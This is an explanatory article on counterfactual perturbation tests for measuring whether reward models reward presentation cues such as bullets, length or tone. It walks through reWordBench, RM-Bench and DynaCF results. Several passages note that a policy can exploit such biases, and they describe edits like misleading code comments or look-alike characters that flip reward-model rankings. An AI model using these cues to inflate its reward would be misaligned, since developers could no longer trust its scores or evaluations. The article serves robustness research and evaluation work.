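# Counterfactual perturbation tests for shortcut reliance in reward models

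## What a perturbation test measures

A counterfactual perturbation test checks whether a reward model scores answers partly by their presentation. The tester takes an answer the model has already scored and changes one feature of its presentation but not its content, for instance by turning a bulleted list into a paragraph or removing compliments to the user. The model then scores the new version, and the tester records how much the score changed and whether the new version still outscores the competing answer.

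### Reward models and their scores

A reward model gives a prompt and response a number meant to track human preference. Developers build them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a set of methods that helped turn raw text predictors into chat assistants. To produce the training data, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which becomes the chosen response; the other becomes the rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a small linear layer added to a language model converts its final hidden state (its internal representation of the text) into one number for the whole response.

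A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, links those numbers to the human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The reward margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected response to the same prompt. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(margin) over all pairs. This loss is 0.69 for a pair with a margin of 0 and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3. Any feature of the text that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, whether bullet points or accurate advice, can lower the loss.

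Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Add the same constant c to both and it cancels:

σ((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the preference probabilities. So scores of 2.1 on a cooking question and 0.4 on a legal question do not show that the cooking answer is better, because training did not fix the zero point for either prompt. A perturbation test therefore uses differences between scores on the same prompt.

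Developers use reward model scores in several ways. In RLHF, the language model under training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy towards responses that score well. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without any retraining. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) adds evaluation, where developers use the scores to judge the output of other models.

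A reward model's bias towards lists, for example, does different damage depending on how the model is used. In best-of-N sampling, it skews the choice among existing answers. In evaluation, it favours whichever model writes more lists. It does the most damage in training, because the policy can learn to write more lists to increase its reward. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) warns that policies will actively exploit such errors.

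### Shortcuts

The problem is older than reward models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions. It had learned to classify the pictures by location instead of shape. Testing it on more pictures with the original layout could not have exposed this, because location and shape give the same answer on those pictures.

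A reward model can also learn shortcuts from preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A model that learned only to pick the list would get about two thirds of those pairs right, and should do about as well on held-out pairs from the same source.

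RewardBench is a widely used benchmark for reward models. Wu and colleagues noticed that in its mathematics problems, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a typeset box and the rejected response always puts it under an "Answer" heading. They found that swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics could lower ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

Length, formatting, tone and jargon are surface cues, meaning properties of how a response presents its content. A shortcut is a cue the model relies on because it predicted preference in the training data, although it does not make the response better. A perturbation test can show that the score changes when the cue changes, but it does not directly show whether the cue makes the response better, which depends on the reader. For example, someone following a recipe may well be better off with numbered steps than with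 a paragraph.

### One pair, worked through

In an invented example, the prompt asks how to keep cut basil fresh. The chosen response has three bullets: trim the stems, stand them in a glass of water, and keep the glass at room temperature and out of the sun. The rejected response is a single sentence that recommends the fridge, which is poor advice because cold turns basil leaves black. The reward model gives the chosen response 2.1 and the rejected response 1.4. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this margin of 0.7 to a 67% probability of preferring the chosen response.

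Now rewrite the chosen response as prose: "Trim the stems, stand them in a glass of water, and keep the glass at room temperature, out of the sun." Every instruction survives and the bullets are gone. This is a counterfactual edit, a change to a response meant to alter one cue and leave everything else as it was. ("Meant to" matters, because edits often do more than their maker intended.)

Suppose the model gives the prose version 1.1. The margin is now 1.1 − 1.4 = −0.3. The margin shift is the margin after the edit minus the margin before it, so here it is −0.3 − 0.7 = −1.0. A negative shift means the chosen response's score fell relative to the other response's. The model now ranks the fridge response first, so the edit has also caused a preference flip, a change in which of the two responses the model scores higher.

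The size of a shift does not by itself determine whether the preference flips. If the chosen response had started at 3.4, it would have stayed comfortably ahead after the same large loss of 1.0.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement in a training method, editing the chosen response while holding the prompt and the rejected response fixed. It also notes that a long or neatly formatted chosen response does not by itself show that the model relies on a shortcut. If the model still prefers the response after the formatting is removed, the preference did not depend on the formatting. Reliance on a cue is therefore a property of a particular model at a particular stage of training, and cannot be determined from the preference data alone.

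### Why a correlation will not do

Plotting score against length for existing responses can't show whether a reward model relies on length, because longer answers usually also contain more content. Suppose one reward model counts correct, relevant points and ignores length, while another simply counts words. A 300-word answer tends to make more such points than a 60-word answer, so both models tend to score longer answers higher, and collecting more responses of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart. More generally, Reber and colleagues note that a comparison of average scores can show a large effect of an attribute on a model that is entirely insensitive to it. Editing a response can distinguish the two models. Padding the 60-word answer to 300 words without adding any points leaves the first model's score unchanged but raises the second's.

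### Where the method comes from

The technique grew out of work on testing language classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing these classifiers without access to their internals. Two of its test types adapt metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that checks how a program's outputs relate to one another when the input changes in a known way.

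In an invariance test, the tester changes something that should not matter. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change the tweet's sentiment, yet Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed this test in 20.8% of cases. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the output more positive. The same classifier's output became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases when negative phrases like this were added.

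Neither test needs labelled data, which makes the idea well suited to reward models. Nobody can name the correct score for the basil answer, but we can still hold that whether it scores higher than bad advice should not depend on its bullets.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests models on items that experts have altered slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. For example, the caption "two chow dogs are face to face" is true of one picture, but changing "two" to "three" makes it false. A model counts as consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every version correctly. Across ten datasets, models performed significantly worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. The researchers cautioned that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". These sets can reveal a fault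 in a model but cannot confirm that it has the right rule, since no expert can write out every nearby variant.

Counterfactually augmented data, from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, put the editing in the hands of crowd workers. The workers revised film reviews so that the opposite sentiment applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed without need. A recurrent neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of originals correctly and 55.7% of the revised ones, not far above a coin toss. (BERT, a larger pretrained model, held up better.)

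Kaushik and colleagues also supplied the notion of spuriousness behind perturbation tests. They argued that statistics alone cannot distinguish legitimate features from spurious ones, since both predict the label, but that causal language can. In causal terms, a feature is spuriously correlated with a label if changing the feature would not change whether the label applies. If the label is "preferred by a careful reader", this is close to the second half of the definition of a shortcut.

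### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

Wu and colleagues applied the invariance idea to reward models. They define robustness as consistent behavior under edits that preserve meaning, and distinguish it from sensitivity, the model's response to edits that alter meaning.

A test for shortcuts needs edits that change the quality of a response as well as edits that preserve it. A reward model that gives every response a score of 1.0 would pass any invariance test, so the tester adds a quality edit, which makes the content better or worse, to check that the score changes accordingly. In the basil example, the tester could keep the bullets and change "at room temperature, out of the sun" to "in the freezer". Suppose the score drops from 2.1 to 1.8.

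| Version of the chosen response | Score | Rejected response | Margin | Margin shift | Probability of preferring the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in bullets | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | – | 67% |
| Same advice, in prose | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 43% |
| Bullets kept, advice now wrong | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 60% |

Adding the bad advice to freeze the basil lowers the response's score slightly. Removing the bullets lowers it more than three times as much, and only that edit changes the ranking. Without the third row, a tester could not tell whether −1.0 is a large change for this model on this prompt.

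The two kinds of edit are less distinct than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues give the example of wrapping a response in quotation marks. This preserves the meaning but arguably makes the response look worse, so a slightly lower score might be fair. They therefore look mainly at the ranking. If both responses get the same quotation marks, both lose equally on style and their order should hold. That does not work for the basil edit, which changes only one response, so the tester has to argue that the prose version is just as good.

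### The order of work

A single flip on one pair is weak evidence about a model, so a test repeats the procedure over many prompts. The order of the steps matters because a bad early choice invalidates the later measurements.

1. Choose the comparison: which cue to test, which response to edit, and whether to add the cue or take it away.
2. Make the edits and check them. For the basil answer, the tester confirms that the bullets have gone, that all three instructions are still there and that the rewriter has not slipped in a fourth.
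3. Score the original and edited responses with the same model, then compute the margin shifts and count the flips.
4. Test the result against chance. Almost any rewording moves a score somewhat, so a shift of −1.0 means little until the tester knows how far scores move from pair to pair and under a placebo edit, a rewrite that changes no cue of interest.
5. Interpret what is left. A shift that survives the earlier steps is evidence that the model relies on the cue. Calling the cue a shortcut takes a further argument, that readers are no better off with the bullets than without them.

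## Choosing which response to edit and in which direction

The basil test removed the bullets from the chosen response and left the rejected response unchanged. The tester could instead have added bullets to the rejected response, reformatted both, or compared two versions of the chosen response. The choice matters because the same reward model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Four designs

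In a chosen-only test, the tester edits the chosen response and keeps the rejected one fixed, so the margin shift equals the change in the chosen response's score. If the edit removes a cue, the shift shows how much the model's preference for the chosen response depended on that cue. Liu and colleagues list DynaCF's use of this design as a limitation because rejected responses can also contain cues that affect the margin.

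In a rejected-only test, the tester edits the worse response, usually by adding the cue, to see whether it can overtake the better one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, give an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scores 4.48. A wrong answer that replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is otherwise identical scores 4.47. A third answer keeps the error and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scores 4.66. Lengthening the wrong answer therefore moves the margin from 0.01 to −0.18, a shift of −0.19 and a preference flip. The example also contains a quality edit: the one word that makes the answer wrong costs it 0.01. (The extra clause does say something, if not much, so this is not a pure change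 of length.)

In a both-sided test, the tester makes the same edit to both responses and checks whether the model still ranks them in the same order.

A no-rival test compares two versions of a single response, one with the cue and one without, as Reber and colleagues do in RATE. The tester can report the average difference in score or the skew rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the version with more of the cue a higher score. The test needs no preference labels, so it works on any response, including new output from a policy. For a model that scores each response separately, a no-rival test on the chosen response gives the same number as a chosen-only test. The rejected response helps show whether that number is large enough to matter. A difference of 0.3 changes few decisions if competing answers usually score 3 points apart, but many if they usually score 0.1 apart.

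### Why a both-sided edit can miss a shortcut

Suppose that adding a cue raises the chosen response's score by b_C and the rejected response's score by b_R. The margin shift then depends on where the tester adds it:

- chosen response only: b_C
- rejected response only: −b_R
- both responses: b_C − b_R

If the cue is worth the same to both responses, the last expression is zero however large the two bonuses are.

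For example, a second invented reward model adds 1.0 to any answer with bullets, regardless of what is in them. Both basil answers start as prose.

| Which answer has bullets | Right answer | Fridge answer | Margin | Margin shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Both | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fridge answer only | 1.9 | 2.4 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Right answer only | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | +1.0 |

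Editing one answer tests whether the cue can raise an answer's reward. Here it can, so a policy trained on this model can collect an extra 1.0 on every prompt by writing lists. Editing both answers tests whether their ranking stays the same. Here it does, so adding bullets to both would not reveal the policy's incentive to write lists. The ranking can reverse when an edit affects the two answers unequally. For example, if bullets added 0.2 to the right answer and 0.9 to the fridge answer, the margin would drop from 0.5 to −0.2.

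### Removing a cue and adding it

The last row of the table shows a test that can miss reliance on a cue. If a model rewards bullets, adding them to the chosen response widens the margin, so a correct ranking cannot flip, and the absence of flips is not evidence about reliance. When the model rewards a cue, only removing it from the chosen response or adding it to the rejected one can overturn a correct ranking. If the model penalizes the cue, only the opposite edits can. A tester who does not know in advance whether the model rewards or penalizes the cue should run both directions.

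Removing bullets from answers that have them shows how much of their current score came from the bullets. Adding bullets to answers that lack them is more useful to a developer about to start RLHF with a policy that mostly writes prose, because it shows how much reward the policy could gain by using bullets.

### Three average effects

The two directions also apply to different sets of responses, since a tester can only remove bullets from responses that have them. For each response, let Y(1) be the version with the cue and Y(0) the version without it. The effect of the cue on that response is

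R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))

where x is the prompt and R the reward model's score. The order of subtraction stays the same whichever version came first. Removing the bullets from the basil answer produced a margin shift of −1.0, so the effect of having bullets was +1.0.

Reber and colleagues take three averages of this effect from the literature on causal inference, where "treatment" here means having the cue:

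- The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers responses that originally had the cue. The tester estimates it by removing the cue.
- The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers responses that originally lacked it. The tester estimates it by adding the cue.
- The average treatment effect (ATE) covers all responses. If p is the share that originally had the cue, ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU.

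Suppose a dataset has 100 responses, of which 30 have bullets and 70 are prose. Most of the bulleted responses are recipes and instructions, while many of the prose responses are condolence notes and other personal letters. Removing the bullets from the first group lowers its scores by 0.8 on average, so the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is +0.8. Adding bullets to the second group lowers its scores by 0.4 on average, so the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is −0.4. The average treatment effect (ATE) over the whole dataset is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.04. A tester who reported only the ATE would conclude that bullets barely affect the model's scores, although they have a strong effect in both groups. With 60 bulleted responses and 40 in prose, the same group effects would give an ATE of +0.32, because the ATE depends on the mix of responses in the dataset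 as well as on the model.

Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the three averages to agree. They point out that human preferences are often asymmetric and that a reward model's might be as well. That seems to me too quick an explanation

A reward model scores each text separately, with no record of which version came first, so if the edits were perfect, taking bullets out of a response and putting them back would give the same score difference. The ATT and the ATU differ because the responses themselves differ. Writers use bullets where they suit the content, so responses with bullets differ from those without in much more than formatting.

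### reWordBench: editing both sides at scale

For reWordBench, Wu and colleagues altered the RewardBench pairs in 28 ways. Nine transformations use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or appending a random Twitter handle. Ten imitate noise from ordinary use, such as typos, machine paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target particular subjects, including Python code and mathematics. The researchers did not tailor any of the transformations to a specific model, and they expect that attacks trained against one would do more damage.

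The study tested ten preference models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven are reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters that score each response. The other three are language models that read both responses and pick one. The main measure is the drop in ranking accuracy, where ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the better response. Flips from wrong to right therefore offset flips from right to wrong.

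Judging rankings instead of raw scores allows for edits that slightly change quality, such as the added quotation marks, but it can miss large changes in the scores. Some transformations changed the scores drastically but barely moved accuracy, as happens when b_C and b_R are both large and nearly equal. Unstable scores could also disrupt reinforcement learning, so the researchers treat the accuracy drops as a lower bound on the harm.

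Some transformations make the same edit to both responses, some alter only the prompt, for instance by enciphering it, and others make opposite edits to the two responses. Two tests on Python code illustrate the difference between same and opposite edits, using comments, which do not change what a program does. In the first, the researchers added the comment "# bad" after every line of both programs. In the second, they added "# bad" to the better program and "# good" to the worse one.

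| Model | Original accuracy | "# bad" in both | "# bad" in the better program, "# good" in the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93% | 93% | 22% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 86% | 89% | 15% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 96% | 94% | 56% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 99% | 42% |

None of the ten models dropped by more than about 20 points with identical comments, and one rose from 70% to 91%. With opposite comments, every model dropped by at least 35 points. A tester who had run only the identical version would have concluded that most of these models did not rely on the shortcut.

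Swapping the answer formats in the mathematics problems also treats the two responses differently, since only the wrong solution gains the typeset box. If the box adds b to the score of either response, the margin goes from m + b to m − b, where m is the margin from content alone. This shift of −2b is twice that of a one-sided edit. Wu and colleagues found that the scores of chosen responses fell and those of rejected responses rose, as expected if the box raises scores.

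The model that dropped from above 95% to 73% was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. A larger model from the same developer fell from 91% to 71%, while InternLM2-20B-Reward went from 94% to 95%. The models all faced the same flaw in the benchmark, but not all of them depended on it. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the flaw and adds that it favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4, but still uses RewardBench because the benchmark remains popular.

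The transformations also changed the models' ranking. Among the seven that score each response, the one with the best original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations. But three of the seven had original accuracies that round to 92% on the full set, so a loss of a point or two can change the leader. Small differences on RewardBench are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model.

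Much of reWordBench measures fragility more than shortcuts. Replacing Latin letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets cut the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 90% to 59%. Human annotators could not have seen the difference, so the model probably did not learn this sensitivity from their preferences. The exchanged answer formats are therefore more informative than the look-alike letters for finding a shortcut. Wu and colleagues shrank many of the accuracy drops by training a model to give paraphrases similar scores.

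### RM-Bench: a grid of styles

*RM-Bench* covers the one-sided and both-sided designs with a single set of rewrites. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then added factual errors to it to make the rejected answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect answer.

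These responses were long and used Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that to make a concise version. Three styles of the chosen response and three of the rejected response give nine pairings:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed, plain | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
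| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Moving along a row restyles only the rejected response, moving down a column restyles only the chosen one, and moving down the diagonal restyles both. The benchmark averages accuracy over the three cells in each condition. In the easy condition, the better answer is longer or more formatted, and in the hard condition, the worse answer is. A model that ignored style would be about equally accurate in all three conditions, while one that rewards length or Markdown would be more accurate in the easy condition and less accurate in the hard one.

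The concise versions are a weak point. In chat, the chosen responses average 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise version. No summary that short can keep all the content, so a model that scores the long wrong answer higher may be rewarding correct material that the short right answer lacks. The gap is much smaller in code, where the detailed version averages 628 tokens and the concise version 503.

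| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard training (2026) | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF (2026) | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
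| Same, experimental 40M version (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

In 2024, the model with the best overall score performed below chance in the hard condition. The two Gemma rows come from *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training pairs to raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, but the overall score barely moved, so the change isn't visible in the overall column. The drop in easy accuracy may not reflect worse judgement, because the original model probably got some of those pairs right on style alone. However, Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

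DynaCF raised hard accuracy by 8.7 points, but it also raised normal accuracy, where style is matched, by 3.8 points. Part of the gain in hard accuracy may therefore come from better judgement of content instead of less reliance on style.

The highest scores in the table are the developers' own, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose models were trained on at least 26 million curated preference pairs. Some newer results aren't useful here because they aren't broken down by difficulty. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5 overall for a system built on a 27-billion-parameter language model. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model, split only by subject.

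A model can reach 93.5% accuracy in the hard condition and still reward style. Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, so a model that adds 1.0 for Markdown will still rank every hard pair correctly if the better response always leads by more than 1.0 on content. Detecting that bonus requires the scores themselves, from a one-sided or no-rival test.

### Matching the design to the question

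| Question | Design | Edit | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model's preference for the better answer depend on the cue? | Chosen-only | Remove the cue | Margin shift and flips |
| Can the cue lift a worse answer above a better one? | Rejected-only | Add the cue | Margin shift and flips |
| Does the ranking survive a change that both answers share? | Both-sided | Same edit to both | Accuracy before and after |
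| Does the model rank by a format that separates right from wrong answers in the data? | Both-sided, with opposite edits | Exchange the formats | Accuracy before and after, and both scores |
| How much do responses that have the cue gain from it? | No-rival | Remove the cue | ATT |
| How much could responses that lack the cue gain from it? | No-rival | Add the cue | ATU |
| What is the cue worth across a given mix of responses? | No-rival | Remove or add, depending on the response | ATE, with the share that had the cue |

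## Making the edits and checking that the content survives

A tester can remove the bullets from a few dozen answers by hand and reread each result. Testing thousands of answers requires a program to make the edits and a check to discard edits that change the content. If an edit removes a warning along with the bullets, a lower score from the reward model may be justified, but the tester will mistake it for evidence of a shortcut.

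### Rules, templates and rewriters

A fixed rule deletes or replaces a pattern in the response, for instance by stripping the asterisks that mark bold text. A template keeps the response's wording and adds fixed text around or after it, like the rows of quotation marks in reWordBench. A language-model rewriter edits the response according to an instruction such as "turn this into prose without changing the content".

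| | Fixed rules | Templates | Language-model rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Time to write and test the rules, then almost nothing | Almost nothing | At least one model call per edit, plus checks and retries |
| Precision | Same input always gives the same output | Same, and the original words stay | Varies from one run to the next |
| Cues it can reach | Markdown, numbering, stock phrases, repeated sentences | Added strings and wrappers | Also tone, jargon, and padding or flattery woven into sentences |
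| Typical damage | Deletes text that only looked redundant; breaks references such as "see step 3" | Produces text nobody would write | Adds, drops or hedges claims |

Rules for editing responses are easy to inspect, but even published ones need testing on real responses before use. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, implemented 39 published code transformations meant to preserve a program's behaviour. They checked up to 20 transformed functions by hand for each transformation and found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

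Template edits are the easiest to trust to preserve meaning, but they can rarely remove a cue already in the response. They can also make the text strange. One reWordBench template appends "and true is true" five times. This removes nothing from the answer, but a lower score could reflect the odd wording.

### The rules in DynaCF

DynaCF makes its edits with fixed rules and no language model. Liu and colleagues make all the edits before training, so the main extra computation is scoring them, and the whole method adds 12–13% overhead to training. The rules come in three profiles.

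The general profile covers chat and safety examples. It has four operations:

- **Format:** remove headings, bullets, numbering, emphasis and surplus blank lines.
- **Length:** shorten redundant text, but only if the chosen response is substantially longer than the rejected one.
- **Verbosity:** delete repeated sentences, redundant summaries and filler phrases.
- **Tone:** replace confident, flattering or formulaic phrases with neutral wording.

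The maths profile is more conservative. It removes greetings, lead-in phrases, headings and emphasis, and it neutralises tone. It has no shortening operation, and it leaves equations, values, reasoning steps and the final answer unchanged.

The code profile works mostly on the text around the code. It trims explanations, deletes phrases such as "here is the solution", and tidies blank lines and trailing spaces. It also removes obvious comments but keeps those that give warnings, invariants (conditions that must always hold) or edge cases. Two operations come close to editing content, namely deleting unsupported claims about efficiency and cutting back tests and examples that serve only as presentation. For example, removing a claim that a function runs in linear time can make the answer worse if the claim is true, or better if it is false.

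Liu and colleagues also trained a model with the general rules alone. It scored 71.5 overall on RM-Bench, compared with 73.1 for the model trained with all three profiles. More than half of that gain came from safety, which rose from 84.9 to 88.7 even though safety examples use the general profile in both cases. Maths rose by 1.3 points and code by 0.6, so the comparison is weak evidence that the specialised rules make better edits.

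Each edit then has to pass some checks:

1. It must not be empty or identical to the original.
2. Its token overlap with the original must be at least 0.55 for the general profile, 0.85 for maths and 0.75 for code.
3. In maths and code, it must keep every number in the original.

DynaCF keeps at most four edits per sample, or six for code, which matches the number of operations in each profile.

### An overlap score by hand

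Liu and colleagues do not give a formula for token overlap. A common choice is to divide the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The bulleted basil answer reads "Trim the stems", "Stand them in a glass of water" and "Keep the glass at room temperature and out of the sun". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, it has 17 distinct words. Now compare it with three other versions:

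- **Prose:** "Trim the stems, stand them in a glass of water, and keep the glass at room temperature, out of the sun."
- **Reversed:** the original with one word added, so that it ends "and not out of the sun".
- **Paraphrase:** "Cut the stalk ends, put the basil in a jar with some water, and leave it at room temperature, away from direct sunlight."

The paraphrase has 22 distinct words and shares eight with the original: "the", "in", "a", "water", "and", "at", "room" and "temperature". The two texts together contain 17 + 22 − 8 = 31 distinct words, so the overlap is 8/31, or 0.26.

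| Version | Shared words | Words in either | Overlap | At least 0.55? | Same advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 17 | 17 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Reversed | 17 | 18 | 0.94 | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 31 | 0.26 | No | Yes |

The check accepts the reversed advice and rejects the sound paraphrase. Measuring overlap as the share of the original's words that survive gives the paraphrase 8/17, or 0.47, which still fails. The problem with "not" gets worse as answers get longer. In an answer with 200 distinct words, adding a "not" gives an overlap of 200/201 = 0.995. If the answer already contains "not" elsewhere, the overlap is exactly 1.

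An edit can keep every number but put them in the wrong places. "Take 2 tablets every 6 hours" and "take 6 tablets every 2 hours" contain the same words and numbers. A dosage question would also normally count as chat or safety, which use the general profile, and that profile has no number check.

DynaCF's rules mostly delete and tidy text, so they are unlikely to add a "not" or swap two numbers. Those errors matter more to a tester who uses DynaCF's thresholds to check a language model's rewrites. DynaCF's own edits may delete too much, since an edit that only deletes can remove up to 45% of a response's distinct words and still pass the general threshold.

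An answer about cleaning a toilet with vinegar might end with a warning never to combine vinegar with bleach, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A rule that removes closing summaries and filler might delete that sentence. If the answer has 80 distinct words and eight of them occur only in the warning, the overlap is 72/80, or 0.90, which is high enough to pass even the threshold for maths. A good reward model should give the edited answer a lower score, but the tester would record the drop as reliance on verbosity. DynaCF explicitly protects warnings only in code comments, and the profile for safety examples has no such protection.

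### How often rewriters change the meaning

A tester will usually need a language model to edit cues such as tone and jargon. Studies from 2025 and 2026 estimate that about 2% to 25% of rewrites change the meaning, depending on the task and the judge.

The most encouraging figures come from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase responses with as little word overlap as possible. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found 39 valid, and a second model flagged only 9 of all 400 as possibly invalid. A token-overlap check would have rejected many of these paraphrases because they were meant to avoid the original words. The one invalid paraphrase among the 40 involved a question with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country. GPT-4.1 was given the response without the question, which would have shown which words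 had to stay.

Restyling does not always preserve content. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model restyle claims from scientific papers. Four researchers from the team judged 282 of the rewrites and found 81.8% consistent with the original. The figure was 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers and 90.0% when the model only had to insert one decorative word. A common fault was adding a hedge before a number, such as changing "30%" to "roughly 30%", which keeps all the original words and numbers but makes the claim harder to refute.

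The judges in that study often disagreed about which rewrites had failed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the labels are the same, and a measure less affected by this gave 0.71. Model judges also disagree. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 rejected 2.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 8.0% of the same 250 paraphrases. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it and what question the judge was asked.

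Telling a model to change as little as possible does not ensure that the content survives. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. Even when told to fix only the grammar or make minimal edits, the models shifted the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to fix the grammar reversed the argument, changing it to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes. The researchers measured the shifts with text embeddings, which also respond to style, but the reversed argument does not depend on the feedback or the embeddings.

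Stronger and weaker rewriters may damage text in different ways. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that deletion accounts for 70–73% of the damage that two weaker models did to documents, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Most of the stronger models' damage came from altering content, so a check that only looks for missing text would miss much of it.

### Stronger checks

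**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two of these lists and equals 1 when they are identical. reWordBench requires a similarity of at least 0.7 for its back-translations, speech-to-text versions and word deletions. For paraphrases, Wu and colleagues rely on small manual checks. Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but the score can also stay high when a "not" is added, because the topic is still the same.

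In a **two-way entailment** check, the tester uses an entailment model to judge whether the edited text follows from the original and whether the original follows from the edited text. The edit has lost something if only the first holds, and added something if only the second does. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) shows that this check can give very different results from embedding similarity. Two styles of rewriting had nearly the same average similarity to their originals, 0.846 and 0.827, but the entailment model accepted 95.1% of rewrites in the first style and 27.8% in the second, where the rewriter had added supplementary text.

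For *D-Judge* (2026), annotators judged whether 100 rewritten responses gave the same amount of actionable information as the originals. Two-way entailment matched their judgements better than embedding similarity did, but its precision was 90.0%, so annotators rejected one in ten of the rewrites it accepted.

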